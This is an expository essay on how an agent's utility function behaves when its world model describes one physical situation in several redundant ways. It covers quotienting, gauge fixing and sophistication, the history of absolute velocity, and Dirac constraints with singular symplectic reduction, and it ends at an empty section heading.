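# Utility functions over redundant descriptions of the world: quotienting, gauge fixing and sophistication

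## When a utility function distinguishes descriptions of the same world

A utility function assigns a real number to each way things might turn out, and an agent that follows one picks the option with the highest expected number. Defining a utility function requires a world model (often called an ontology), which is a set of states the agent uses to describe the world, with rules for how the states change and what the agent observes in each. The utility function takes these states, or whole histories of them, as inputs. Many world models, including the standard model of particle physics, can describe a single physical situation in many ways. This redundancy doesn't affect the model's predictions, because all the descriptions of a situation lead to the same observations. But a utility function can assign different numbers to two descriptions of the same situation, and then the agent prefers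 one to the other although nothing real differs between them.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a more general problem of this kind. Suppose an agent wants to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, and its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the function loses its inputs. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* describes the same difficulty for an agent that has unlimited computing power and only has to make diamonds, because someone still has to write a function that picks out the diamond in the agent's model. Redundancy is a mild version of the problem, because the agent keeps its old states and learns only that some differences among them were never differences in the world. One can therefore work out exactly what happens.

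### Two particles on a line

One example is a world with two particles on an infinite line. The model's states are pairs of positions (x1, x2), but only the separation d = x2 − x1 is real, with d positive when particle 2 is to the right of particle 1. Adding the same number to both positions gives another description of the same situation, so (0, 3), (2, 5) and (−4, −1) all describe a world with d = 3. The agent's utility function is U = x1, so it wants particle 1 as far to the right as possible.

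Physicists use a version of this world as a toy model. In *A change of perspective* (2018), N particles of unit mass move on a line, and the Lagrangian (the function that determines their equations of motion) excludes the kinetic energy of the centre of mass. For two particles, the Lagrangian is a quarter of the squared rate of change of d, minus a potential energy that depends only on d. The physics therefore does not depend on position or velocity relative to the background line.

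The shifts form a group, so one shift followed by another is a shift, and every shift has an inverse. The orbit of a description is the set of all descriptions that the group can reach from it. If we plot the states with x1 across and x2 up, the orbits are the lines that rise at 45 degrees, one for each value of d. Other groups can have orbits of other shapes. *Invariants* (2024) gives the example of rotations about a point, whose orbits are the circles centred on that point and the point by itself. A function is invariant if it has the same value everywhere on each orbit. The separation d is invariant. Any constant function is too, but it doesn't distinguish between orbits.

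The parts of a description that change under the redundancy, here x1, x2 and their midpoint, are surplus structure. The phrase comes from the philosopher Michael Redhead, and *Empirical Equivalence, Artificial Gauge Freedom and a Generalized Kretschmann Objection* (2009) explains it as a part of the formal structure that isn't claimed to refer to anything in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) recounts an example from an experiment by Michael Faraday. Charging the outside of a hollow metal vessel raises the electric potential of everything inside it but has no physical effect on the contents, whereas raising the temperature would burn them. James Clerk Maxwell concluded that the potential was "a mere scientific concept". An agent that valued high potential for its own sake would be valuing surplus structure, as the agent that values x1 does.

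The mathematics alone does not establish that x1 is surplus. Bradley and Weatherall (2025) argue in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* that a symmetry establishes redundancy only together with a view about which facts the theory ought to be able to express. If there is a wall at the point 0, x1 is the distance from the wall, which an agent could reasonably want to increase. In a model that also records the wall's position w, the invariant quantity is x1 − w. *Why Gauge?* (2013) makes a similar point about ships. Measuring a ship's position requires a reference, and a redundant variable is typically one component of a relative quantity whose other component belongs to another system. The same is true of Maxwell's vessel: if a conductor runs from the earth through a hole in the vessel, the relation between the contents and that conductor does change with the charge.

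If there is no wall, the agent cannot even find out what x1 is. Gomes (2021), in *Why gauge?*, endorses an argument of this kind by the philosopher David Wallace. Observation is a physical process, so if shifts leave all the dynamics unchanged, no process inside the world can produce a record of x1.

### The condition for a utility to pass to the quotient

The quotient is the space whose points are the orbits. Each orbit in the example has its own value of d, so the quotient is a line with coordinate d. The quotient map q sends every description to its orbit. A utility U on descriptions defines a utility on the quotient if there is a function V on orbits with U(x) = V(q(x)) for every description x. Such a V exists exactly when U is constant on every orbit.

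To prove this, suppose first that V exists, and let x and y be two descriptions in the same orbit. Then q(x) = q(y), so U(x) = V(q(x)) = V(q(y)) = U(y), and U is constant on the orbit. Now suppose instead that U is constant on every orbit. Define V at an orbit as the value of U at any description in it, which is well defined because U has the same value at all of them. V is unique because every orbit contains at least one description, and U determines the value of V there. *Representing and Learning Functions Invariant Under Crystallographic Groups* (2023) relies on the same equivalence for functions that repeat with the pattern of a crystal.

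Statisticians use a version that is easier to apply. A maximal invariant is a function that is constant on each orbit and takes different values on different orbits. A function is invariant if and only if it is a function of the maximal invariant, a result that *On the Limits of Topological Data Analysis for Statistical Inference* (2020) credits to Eaton (1989). The separation d is a maximal invariant, since if two states have the same d, shifting one of them by the difference in x1 turns it into the other. So the utilities that pass to the quotient in the two-particle world are exactly the functions of d, and U = x1 is not one of them.

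This failure can change what an agent chooses, because each outcome can be redescribed separately. Suppose U = x1, option A leads to d = 1 and option B leads to d = 3. If A is described as (0, 1) and B as (2, 5), the agent picks B, by 2 to 0. If B is instead described as (−4, −1), which is just as accurate, the agent picks A, by 0 to −4. Shifting x1 by the same amount in every outcome would be harmless, since it would only add a constant to U, but nothing in this world fixes a common origin for the two outcomes. This redundancy in the inputs to U is different from the redundancy in the utility scale, which has been studied since 1944. U and αU + β, with α positive, rank all options alike, gambles included, so a change of scale cannot reverse the agent's choice.

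### What becomes of U = x1

*Quotienting* means replacing the states of the model with their orbits. The new model contains only d, and U = x1 is undefined there because the orbit with d = 3, for example, contains descriptions with every possible x1. Someone therefore has to write a new utility function, but the agent at least cannot act on a distinction that its model no longer contains.

*Gauge fixing* means using a rule to choose one description from each orbit and evaluating U there. The chosen descriptions form a section, which in the plane of x1 and x2 is a curve that crosses each 45-degree line once. Gomes (2024), in *Representational conventions and invariant structure*, states that every orbit must contain a description that satisfies the rule, and no orbit may contain more than one. The resulting function is always invariant, since every description in an orbit leads to the same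 representative, but it depends on which rule is chosen.

| Rule | Representative | Utility | What the agent then wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | (0, d) | 0 | nothing; all outcomes tie |
| x2 = 0 | (−d, 0) | −d | particle 1 far to the right of particle 2 |
| x1 + x2 = 0 (centre the pair) | (−d/2, d/2) | −d/2 | particle 1 far to the right of particle 2 |
| x2 = 2·x1 | (d, 2d) | d | particle 1 far to the left of particle 2 |

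The utilities −d and −d/2 differ only in scale, so the agent makes the same choices whether it puts particle 2 at the origin or centres the pair. The other two rules change its choices. With x1 = 0 the agent is indifferent to everything, and with x2 = 2·x1 its preferences are the reverse of those it has with x2 = 0. More generally, for any function s, we can represent the orbit with separation d by the description in which x1 = s(d). This is a legitimate section, and it gives the utility s(d). So unless there is some reason to prefer one rule to another, the instruction to fix a gauge and then evaluate U puts no constraint on the answer beyond invariance.

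Physics does sometimes supply a reason. *Boundaries, frames and the issue of physical covariance* (2024) explains that many gauge-fixing rules amount to choosing a reference frame, which can be relational, such as the centre of mass. In these terms, −d is the position of particle 1 as seen from particle 2, −d/2 is its position as seen from the midpoint, and 0 is its position as seen from itself. *Edge modes as reference frames and boundary actions from post-selection* (2021) gives a general recipe for turning any function of the positions into an invariant one, which is to pick a reference particle, suppose that it sits at some point x, and move everything else along with it. With particle 2 as the reference, U becomes x − d, and if x is the same for every outcome, it only shifts the utility scale. Gomes works through the centre-of-mass rule for particles of any mass, and for two particles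 it turns x1 into −d·m2/(m1 + m2). This is −d/2 when the masses are equal, close to 0 when particle 1 is much heavier, and close to −d when particle 2 is much heavier.

De Blanc's translation method works like gauge fixing. It maps the states of the new model to states of the old one and gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. If the new model is the quotient, and the map sends each orbit to one of its own descriptions, the map is a section. But de Blanc allowed the map to be random, so that a new state leads to a probability distribution over old states, and wanted it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how the states are labeled. For the two particles, that requirement would exclude every rule in the table, because each rule uses the point 0 and no point of the line is structurally special. The requirement seems to call for a distribution that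 treats all the descriptions in an orbit alike.

*Group averaging* replaces U with its mean over each orbit under such a distribution. De Blanc worked with finite models, where an even distribution always exists. One also exists for the rotations of a circle. If the particles were on a circle of circumference L, with positions running from 0 to L, the mean of x1 over all rotations would be L/2 whatever their separation. This mean is invariant, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one separation to another.

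On the infinite line even this much is unavailable. A uniform probability distribution over shifts would have to give every interval of length 1 the same probability p. Infinitely many such intervals fit side by side on the line, so the total is infinite if p is positive and zero if p is zero, and it is never 1. The general fact, which *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) states for the groups that matter here, is that the invariant measure on a group has a finite total exactly when the group is compact. (A circle of rotations is compact; a line of shifts, along which one can travel forever, is not.)

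Averaging the utility x1 over a limited range of shifts, and then letting the range grow, does not give a value that is the same for every shifted description. Over shifts a from −R to R, the mean of x1 + a is x1, which still depends on the description. Over shifts from 0 to R, it is x1 + R/2, which grows without limit. No other averaging procedure can work, because shifting the description by any nonzero amount would have to add that amount to the mean and also leave the mean unchanged. Bounded utilities do a little better. If U is 1 when particle 1 is to the right of the origin and 0 otherwise, the averages converge as the range grows, but they converge to 1/2 for ranges centred on zero and to 1 for ranges that start at zero and extend to the right, so the answer still depends on the choice of range.

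*Sophistication* keeps the positions x1 and x2 in the model but counts shifted copies as isomorphic, meaning that they share all the structure that matters and so represent the same situation. Bradley and Weatherall summarise this as changing the theory's interpretation while leaving its formalism alone. A utility function is admissible only if it assigns the same value to all shifted copies, so x2 − x1 is admissible and x1 is not, although x1 can still be used in calculations. The admissible functions are exactly those that pass to the quotient, so sophistication and quotienting agree about U. They differ in what else one can do with the descriptions that sophistication retains, and philosophers dispute how deep that difference is.

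### What to ask of a strategy

The two-particle world is an easy case because its quotient is a line and it has many good sections. For harder redundancies, it helps to ask a fixed set of questions about each strategy. The first is whether the strategy gives the agent a well-defined utility, meaning one number for each physical situation. Gauge fixing always does, but quotienting does not for U = x1. Gauge fixing does badly on the second question, which is whether the strategy leads to one utility function, up to a change of scale, or to a different one for each arbitrary choice made along the way.

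A carelessly chosen rule can easily make the utility discontinuous. Suppose the rule puts particle 1 at the origin when d is less than 1, and particle 2 at the origin otherwise. The utility is then 0 for every separation below 1 and drops to −1 when d reaches 1, so an agent near the threshold would sacrifice a lot to prevent a microscopic movement. On the line, a better rule avoids this problem, but for some of the redundancies in physics no continuous rule covers every case.

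Locality matters when the world contains more particles. If we add a third particle and centre all three, counting them equally, the utility of particle 1's position becomes x1 − (x1 + x2 + x3)/3. Moving particle 3 to the right by 300 units then lowers the agent's utility by 100 units, even if particle 3 is far away and unrelated to particle 1. Gomes notes the corresponding effect for subsystems, in which the particles shared by two overlapping groups have different positions when each group is described from its own centre of mass. An agent with this kind of utility has to keep track of the whole world to evaluate one part of it.

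The agent's original utility, U = x1, favoured moving particle 1 to the right, but in a world where only d is real, there is no such thing as moving the pair to the right. The utility −d keeps part of the original goal, since it still favours particle 1 being to the right of the other particle. We can't determine from orbits and sections whether −d is what the agent's designer intended all along or a new goal that shares some notation with the old one.

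## Absolute velocity and the choice of which differences are redundant, from 1687

Shifts in the two-particle world were redundant by stipulation, but in actual physics someone has to argue that a difference isn't real. The oldest case with a long record of argument is a body's velocity through space itself.

In the *Principia* (1687), Isaac Newton held that bodies move through an absolute space, which stays the same whatever bodies it contains. Each body then has an absolute velocity, which is its velocity through that space rather than relative to another body. As Gryb (2025) points out in *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, Newton also proved, in Corollary V, that nobody inside an isolated system can detect a uniform velocity of the whole system.

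G. W. Leibniz attacked absolute space in letters of 1715 and 1716 to Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman who defended Newton. Suppose God had created all matter three feet further east, or had given everything the same additional velocity. The distances between bodies and their relative motions would be the same. Leibniz held that God does nothing without a reason (the principle of sufficient reason), and that nothing could favour one of these arrangements over another. He also held that situations that agree in every discernible respect are a single situation (the identity of indiscernibles). Fletcher (2018), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, counts Leibniz's two shifts among the classic arguments that a theory contains surplus structure. Clarke replied that God's will alone could be a sufficient reason, and that if God suddenly stopped a moving universe, its contents would feel a shock.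 But any shock would come from a change of velocity, so it is not evidence for absolute velocity.

### What a boost leaves unchanged

The second of Leibniz's shifts is now called a Galilean boost. It replaces the position x(t) of every particle with x(t) + vt, where v is the same constant velocity for all particles. The separation between any two particles does not change, because the added terms cancel. Every velocity changes by v, so relative velocities and accelerations stay the same. Newton's second law equates mass times acceleration with force, and gravitational forces depend only on masses and separations. Neither side of the equation changes, so the boosted history obeys the law if and only if the original history does.

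If we add ½bt² to every position instead of vt, the separations and forces are again unchanged, but every acceleration increases by b. Mass times acceleration then differs from the force by the mass times b, so Newton's second law fails. Newton's laws therefore allow the whole universe to have any uniform velocity, but not a uniform acceleration.

Rotation is a kind of acceleration that an observer can detect without looking outside the system. Newton imagined two globes joined by a cord and spinning about their midpoint. If each globe has mass m and is at distance r from the midpoint, and they turn at ω radians per second, the tension in the cord is mω²r. For globes of 1 kilogram at a distance of 1 metre, turning at 2 radians per second, the tension is 4 newtons. Without rotation it is zero, although the globes are 2 metres apart in both cases. The water in a spinning bucket also has a concave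 surface, even when it is at rest relative to the bucket. Leibniz's view that all motion is relative did not explain these effects.

### Keeping acceleration without velocity

In absolute space, acceleration is the rate of change of absolute velocity, so anyone who needed acceleration seemed to have to accept absolute velocity too. Galilean spacetime, which the philosopher Howard Stein discussed in a 1967 paper on Newtonian space-time, has acceleration but no absolute velocity. It has a duration between any two events, a distance between any two simultaneous events, and a distinction between straight (unaccelerated) and curved paths through spacetime, but no fact about whether two events at different times happened in the same place.

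Acceleration is invariant under boosts, although the velocities in its usual definition are not. A boost by v adds vt to a particle's position x(t), so it changes the difference x(t + h) − x(t), which we use to calculate velocity, by vh. We can calculate acceleration directly from positions at three times, by dividing x(t + h) − 2x(t) + x(t − h) by h² and letting h shrink to zero. The boost adds v(t + h) − 2vt + v(t − h) to this expression before the division, and that sum is zero.

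In *World Enough and Space-Time* (1989), the philosopher John Earman turned this example into a general test. A dynamical symmetry rearranges matter in spacetime in a way that turns any history the laws allow into another they allow. A spacetime symmetry preserves the fixed structure of spacetime. Earman's two principles are that every dynamical symmetry should be a spacetime symmetry, and vice versa.

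| Spacetime structure | Transformations that preserve it | Fit with Newton's laws |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute space and time | Constant shifts and rotations | Boosts preserve the laws but not the structure, so the first principle fails |
| Galilean spacetime | Constant shifts and rotations, and boosts | Both principles hold |
| Only durations, and distances at each time | Shifts and rotations that vary with time in any way | Accelerating shifts preserve the structure but not the laws, so the second principle fails |

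*Symmetry and Equivalence* (Belot 2013) gives a simple example of a theory that violates the second principle. A particle oscillates about the origin of a plane, but the theory's proponent denies that the origin is special or that the plane contains anything else. The equations then depend on a privileged point that the proponent does not count as real.

### Why an unneeded quantity should be unreal

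Earman's reason for the first principle was that a theory should not have more spacetime structure than its laws need. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, objects that this doesn't explain why we should disbelieve in the extra structure. If absolute velocities exist, a particle's absolute velocity now helps determine its absolute velocity later, so they are not idle. Being able to write the laws without mentioning a quantity is not obviously evidence that the quantity doesn't exist.

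Dasgupta argues instead that absolute velocity is undetectable, and that we should avoid undetectable structure when an otherwise equally good theory does without it. The argument that it is undetectable is of the same kind as the one that showed x1 to be unobservable. Suppose a speedometer for absolute motion displays "at rest" when given a body at rest and "moving" when given a moving one. We give it a resting body and it displays "at rest". Now consider a world exactly like this one except that everything moves 5 miles per hour faster to the north. The body in that world is moving, but all the relative positions are the same, including those that make up the letters on the screen, so the screen still reads "at rest". Because the laws hold in that world too, no device that obeys them can work as we supposed.

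Dasgupta thinks it was rational for Newton to believe in absolute velocity, even though Newton knew he could not detect it. Newton had a good argument for absolute acceleration and did not know of Galilean spacetime, which has absolute acceleration without absolute velocity. A quantity that varies under a symmetry may be surplus structure, but someone still has to produce an equally good theory that omits it.

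### Symmetries that relate different situations

Whether we can generalise from boosts and treat whatever varies under a symmetry of the laws as surplus depends on what counts as a symmetry. Belot shows that this rule is absurd under a common definition, on which a symmetry is any transformation that takes solutions of the theory's equations to solutions. Exchanging any two solutions while leaving the others in place is then a symmetry, so the rule implies that the two represent the same situation. Since this holds for every pair, all the solutions form a single orbit. The only admissible utility functions would be constants, and the agent would be indifferent between all possible outcomes.

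Mathematicians usually work with narrower definitions. The most common one admits only smooth transformations of the theory's variables, such as position and time, that take solutions to solutions. For most theories of several Newtonian particles, this gives the familiar spacetime symmetries. But for a weight on a spring, it admits transformations that connect a weight that never moves to one that swings by any amount. In units where the weight's acceleration is −x, its possible motions are x = A cos t + B sin t. Adding a cos t + b sin t to the position, for any numbers a and b, turns each of these into another possible motion, with A + a in place of A and B + b in place of B.

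The heat equation has the same feature, since adding a fixed solution to any solution gives another solution. A bar at a uniform temperature is then in the same orbit as a bar with one hot end, so no admissible utility function could express an agent's preference for the hot end.

Belot also tries definitions based on other formulations of mechanics. One requires a symmetry to preserve the Lagrangian, and another requires it to preserve the energy function and the geometry of the space of positions and momenta. Both exclude boosts, the case that motivated the rule, because boosts change kinetic energy. Both also still allow too many transformations. The first leaves the problem of the weight on a spring unsolved. The second connects a planet's circular orbit to elongated ones whose long axes have the same length. If that length is 300 million kilometres, the planet on the circular orbit stays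 150 million kilometres from its star, while on an ellipse of eccentricity 0.9 its distance varies between 15 and 285 million. An agent that wanted the planet to keep its oceans would have to treat these orbits as equally good.

Luc, in *Arguments from scientific practice in the debate about the physical equivalence*, reads such counterexamples as sharing a form: scientists treat the solutions as representing different situations, so they do. The examples are persuasive because the practice is so clear. Nobody who uses the heat equation, for instance, thinks that all its solutions describe the same bar.

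### Adding a condition about observation

Dasgupta accepts Belot's examples against purely formal definitions and adds the condition that a symmetry must preserve everything observable as well as the laws. One way to make this precise uses plain reports such as "the trolley travelled two metres", which experimenters can accept without deciding what space and time are ultimately like. A transformation preserves everything observable if the same reports are correct before and after it, provided we transform the observer's frame of reference along with everything else. Boosts meet this test, but the transformation that starts a motionless weight swinging does not, because a swinging weight looks different from a motionless one.

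We can then no longer determine what the symmetries are by mathematics alone. Dasgupta's example is to multiply every mass by the same factor and adjust the gravitational constant to compensate. Even if this preserves the laws, nobody has experienced such a change, and whether things would look the same may depend on one's view of consciousness.

A case that Dasgupta credits to the philosopher David Baker shows that preserving laws and observations is not enough to make two descriptions equivalent. In it, two kinds of particle, Aons and Bons, behave identically except under special conditions. Switching the kind of every particle that never meets those conditions preserves the laws and changes no observation. If we put the two descriptions in one orbit, a vault of Aons that nobody ever tests is no different from a vault of untested Bons, and an agent that wants Aons can't prefer the first.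 Dasgupta calls this result unwelcome and avoids it by applying the argument to properties, not to whole descriptions. Being an Aon is detectable, since a test would reveal it, and "being an untested Aon" is built out of detectable properties, whereas absolute velocity is not. Keeping the difference between untested Aons and untested Bons seems right for utilities as well, because we often care about things that nobody will check.

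Fletcher agrees that the argument against surplus structure depends on observation, but doubts that we can settle what is observable before interpreting the theory. His examples include the report "My only firecracker went off at event p". If this counts as an observation report about the spacetime point p itself, any transformation that moves p to another point changes an observable fact and so cannot be a symmetry. We would like to exclude the report because nobody can observe which point it was, but that already assumes a view about what the theory's points represent.

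Fletcher therefore proposes that physicists start with a theory and a provisional list of observable quantities, look for quantities the theory does not need, and keep revising both the theory and the list as new arguments or experiments come in. Newton's bucket was one such argument. An experimental example is parity, the exchange of left and right. Before 1956 physicists commonly assumed that the laws do not distinguish a process from its mirror image. Then C. S. Wu and colleagues found a difference between the two in the radioactive decay of cobalt-60.

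### Redundant for what purpose?

Gryb calls the search for conditions that pick out exactly the redundant transformations "Belot's Problem". In his solution, the answer depends on what the model is meant to describe. He looks for a set of quantities that is sufficient to describe the phenomena under study and contains nothing unnecessary. These quantities must also have their own equations, so that their present values alone determine how they evolve. The redundant transformations are those that change the description but leave every quantity in the set unchanged.

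The same equations can have different redundancies in different uses, as Galileo's ship illustrates. In his *Dialogue* of 1632, Galileo described a closed cabin in which flies, fish and dripping water behave the same whether the ship is standing still or sailing smoothly. A model of the cabin's contents needs only positions and velocities relative to their common centre of mass, so boosts are redundant. If the passengers can see the shore through an open window, boosting the cabin alone changes something observable, so the model must include the ship's motion relative to the shore.

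For the closed cabin, Gryb replaces Newton's equations with ones that leave the motion of the centre of mass undetermined. Under these equations, the accelerating shifts that failed earlier, x(t) + ½bt², are also redundant, provided they apply to everything in the model. The laws therefore don't fix the group uniquely, because two formulations that agree about all the relative motions can have different symmetries.

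If we multiply all distances by 4 and all times by 8 in a solution of Newton's equations for a planet and a fixed star, we get another solution, so an orbit that takes one year becomes a larger one that takes eight. Astronomers can tell these orbits apart because they can use other planets and the Earth's rotation as rulers and clocks. A model of the whole universe would have no external ruler, and Gryb argues that in cosmology overall size is redundant, although the rate of expansion is not.

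This does not meet Belot's challenge to find a purely formal definition, and Gryb thinks no such definition is possible. Someone still has to decide which phenomena the model is for. But it does explain why the weight on a spring seemed such a strong counterexample, since people normally use that model for a weight in a room that also contains a ruler.

### Fixing the group before choosing a strategy

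Quotienting, gauge fixing and sophistication all start from a given group, so none of them can correct a bad choice of group. Enlarging the group merges orbits and can only reduce the set of admissible utilities. Consider histories of two particles on a line. If only constant shifts are redundant, a utility can depend on the velocity of particle 1. Adding boosts rules out that utility but still allows one that depends on particle 1's acceleration. If shifts can vary freely in time, a utility can depend only on the separation and its changes. If changes of scale are also redundant, the agent can care whether the separation doubles but not whether it is a metre or a mile.

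If the group of transformations treated as redundant is too small, spurious preferences like those described earlier remain. In Newton's absolute space, a utility function may depend on absolute velocity (an agent might value being absolutely at rest), but the agent could never observe how well it was doing. A group that is too large makes the agent indifferent to something real. Suppose a passenger in Galileo's closed cabin wants to reach port. The ship's velocity is redundant in a model of the cabin's contents, so any admissible utility function assigns the same value to sailing home and lying at anchor. The passenger's wish is still sensible, because the port exists and the ship is either approaching it or not. A criterion based on what the agent can currently observe is therefore too strict for a utility function. The model used to choose the group has to include whatever the utility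 function refers to, even if the agent can't currently see it.

Parity shows that even a well-supported choice can turn out to be wrong. Someone who had built a world model in 1955 that merged each process with its mirror image would have had to separate them after the cobalt experiment and write new utilities for the separated states. Fletcher suggests that when we are unsure whether a symmetry is exact, we might choose sophistication over quotienting, since sophistication is easier to undo.

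## Passing to the space of equivalence classes, from Dirac's constraints to singular quotients

Once we have settled on the group, we can quotient by it. When the states of the two-particle world were pairs of positions, that meant replacing x1 and x2 with d. In mechanics a state also includes momenta, and quotienting takes two steps. We first discard the states that the theory rules out, then merge the remaining states that differ only by the redundancy. The same equation determines which states we discard and which we merge.

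### How a constraint generates a redundancy

Physicists define each particle's momentum as the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to the particle's velocity. Usually one can recover the velocities from the momenta. Dirac (1950), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics*, worked out what happens when one can't. The positions and momenta then satisfy one or more equations φ(q, p) = 0, whatever the velocities are. Physicists now call these equations constraints, although Dirac's paper never uses the word, according to nLab's *constrained mechanics*.

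In the two-particle world the Lagrangian is w²/4 − V(d), where w is the rate of change of d and V is the potential energy. Since w is the velocity of particle 2 minus the velocity of particle 1, the momenta are p1 = −w/2 and p2 = w/2. So p1 + p2 = 0 in every possible motion.

The function φ = p1 + p2 also generates the shifts. To see how, we need the Poisson bracket of two functions f and g of the state:

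[f, g] = the sum, over the particles, of (∂f/∂x)(∂g/∂p) − (∂f/∂p)(∂g/∂x)

This is the rate at which f changes under the transformation that g generates. If g is the energy, for example, the transformation is the passage of time. For φ, the brackets are [x1, φ] = [x2, φ] = 1 and [p1, φ] = [p2, φ] = 0, so the transformation that φ generates moves both particles along the line at the same rate and leaves their momenta unchanged.

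In Dirac's equations of motion, a function g changes at the rate [g, H] + v[g, φ], where H is the energy function and v is a coefficient that the equations don't determine. Here H = (p2 − p1)²/4 + V(d), so x1 changes at the rate v − (p2 − p1)/2 and x2 at the rate v + (p2 − p1)/2. Therefore v is the velocity of the midpoint, and it can be any function of time. But d changes at the rate p2 − p1, which doesn't depend on v.

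Dirac called a constraint first class if its bracket with every other constraint is zero in all states that satisfy the constraints. Each first-class constraint adds one arbitrary function of time to the solution. Gryb builds on this idea by identifying redundant structure with whatever the laws leave undetermined. In some theories a constraint also generates evolution in time, which causes further problems. Conversely, according to *Léon Rosenfeld's general theory of constrained Hamiltonian dynamics* (2016), Rosenfeld showed before Dirac that a Lagrangian with local symmetries, whose transformations can vary freely from moment to moment or from place to place, always leads to constraints.

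For an agent with U = x1, the arbitrary function v is a more serious problem than the undetectability of x1. Even if the agent knows today's state exactly, the solutions with v = 0 and v = 1 both start from that state and give different values of x1 tomorrow, so the agent can't calculate the utility of any plan. It can if U depends only on d.

Philosophers still dispute whether every first-class constraint generates a redundancy by itself. Electromagnetism has two such constraints at each point of space. Brian Pitts argued in 2014 that one of them alone makes a real physical change, and that only a suitable combination of the two generates a redundancy. In *First-class constraints generate gauge transformations in electromagnetism*, Pooley and Wallace (2022) defended the usual view that each constraint generates one by itself. In *First-Class Constraints, Gauge Transformations, de-Ockhamization,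 and Triviality*, Pitts (2022) conceded an error in one section of the earlier paper but kept its main claim. Pitts replied that Pooley and Wallace use "generates" so weakly that it would also apply to a constraint in a theory of massive light that everyone agrees generates no redundancy. The two-particle world avoids this dispute because it has only one constraint.

### The reduced phase space

The phase space of the two particles has four coordinates, x1, x2, p1 and p2. The constraint p1 + p2 = 0 restricts the states to a three-dimensional surface, and merging the states that differ by a shift leaves the two-dimensional reduced phase space, with coordinates d and p2. Each first-class constraint removes two dimensions, one because it restricts the states and one because it generates a redundancy among those that remain.

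Marsden and Weinstein (1974), in *Reduction of symplectic manifolds with symmetry*, gave a general construction of this kind, now known as symplectic reduction, and applied it to rigid bodies, fluid flow and general relativity. The name comes from the symplectic structure that defines the Poisson bracket on a phase space. The construction starts with a group of symmetries and the conserved quantities that generate them, such as total momentum for shifts and angular momentum for rotations. One keeps only the states in which these quantities have chosen values, then divides by the transformations that preserve those values. The result is a smaller phase space with its own Poisson bracket, and any invariant energy function on the original space determines the motion on the smaller space.

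*A Universal Reduction Procedure for Hamiltonian Group Actions* (Arms, Cushman and Gotay, 1991) sets out the conditions for this theorem. The states with the chosen values must form a smooth surface. The group must act freely on it, meaning that no transformation except the identity leaves any state unchanged. The group must also act properly, which prevents orbits from crowding together. Shifts of two particles satisfy all three conditions, but Arms and colleagues describe the cases that don't as "the rule rather than the exception".

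### A particle with no angular momentum

The simplest failure occurs for a particle moving in a plane with zero angular momentum, with rotations about the origin as the redundancy. *Singular Angular Momentum Mappings* (Gotay and Bos, 1986) solved this problem in any number of dimensions. In the plane, a state consists of a position (x, y) and a momentum (px, py), and the angular momentum is L = x·py − y·px. This is zero exactly when the position and momentum are parallel (or one of them is zero), so the particle moves along a line through the origin.

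We can rotate any such state until the line is horizontal, and then describe it by its position q and momentum p along the line. Two rotations make the line horizontal, and they differ by a half turn, which changes the signs of both numbers. For example, a particle 3 units to the right of the origin and moving left with momentum 2 is (3, −2). After a half turn it is 3 units to the left and moving right, which is (−3, 2). The reduced phase space is therefore the plane of pairs (q, p), with (q, p) and (−q, −p) treated as the same point.

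We can picture this space by keeping only the half of the plane where q is at least 0. Each merged pair with q ≠ 0 has exactly one member there. On the edge, where q = 0, the points (0, p) and (0, −p) are still the same state, so we glue the upper half of the edge to the lower half. Doing this with a sheet of paper makes a cone, whose tip is the state in which the particle is at rest at the origin.

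The invariants give the same result. Let a = q², b = p² and c = qp. None of them changes when q and p both change sign, and together they determine the pair up to that change, because a and b give the sizes of q and p, and c says whether their signs agree. They satisfy

ab = c², with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

If we write s = (a + b)/2 and t = (a − b)/2, the relation becomes s² = t² + c², which is the equation of a circular cone.

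Here a is the squared distance from the origin, b is the squared momentum, and c is the dot product of position and momentum. For a particle with angular momentum L, they satisfy ab = c² + L². If L isn't zero, the reduced space is s² = t² + c² + L², a smooth bowl without a tip. *Monodromy in Prolate Spheroidal Harmonics* (2020) shows a similar change for a particle on a sphere with symmetry about one axis. Its reduced space is smooth when the angular momentum about that axis is nonzero, and has two conical points when it is zero.

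In a mechanics problem one could avoid the tip by choosing another value of L, but in gauge theories, as Arms and colleagues note, the constraints require the corresponding momentum to be zero. Zero is often a singular value, as it is in all but two of the standard examples listed in *Variations on Homological Reduction* (2007).

### Why the tip is where the stabiliser jumps

The stabiliser of a state is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. If the particle is at rest at the origin, every rotation leaves its state unchanged, so the stabiliser is the whole group. For any other state, the stabiliser contains only the identity. The orbit of the state at rest at the origin is a single point, while all the nearby orbits are circles.

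The jump also keeps the constraint surface from being smooth. A small rotation changes (x, y, px, py) in the direction (−y, x, −py, px). The derivatives of L with respect to those variables are (py, −px, −y, x), the same four numbers reordered and with some signs changed. So where rotation doesn't move the state, the derivatives are all zero, and the equation L = 0 doesn't define a smooth surface. The same is true of every conserved quantity that generates a symmetry. In *Proper group actions and symplectic stratified spaces*, Bates and Lerman say more generally that the more symmetric a state is, the more singular the map from states to conserved quantities is there.

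Discrete transformations can produce singular points too, so the choice of group matters. *The N-Body Problem on Coadjoint Orbits* (2025) considers the states of several bodies moving in space with nonzero total angular momentum. The quotient by rotations alone is smooth. Adding reflections to the group makes the quotient singular wherever all the positions and momenta lie in one plane, because reflection in that plane leaves such a state unchanged. Treating the difference between left and right as redundant therefore introduces singularities, whether or not the laws respect the symmetry.

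Sjamaar and Lerman (1991), in *Stratified Symplectic Spaces and Reduction*, showed how to do mechanics on these quotients when the group is compact. They sort the states by type of stabiliser and quotient each type separately. Each resulting piece is a smooth phase space, and the pieces fit together in a regular way. The cone has two pieces, the tip and everything else. Miyamoto (2019), in *Singular Symplectic Reduction*, describes a harder, six-dimensional case whose quotient has a singular point that no stretching or bending can turn into an ordinary point of six-dimensional space.

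The motion never carries a state from one piece to another. If the particle is at rest at the origin, it stays there under any rotationally invariant energy function, because there is no direction in which it could start to move. An agent that wants to move it away from the origin can't do so with invariant forces alone.

### Utilities near a singular point

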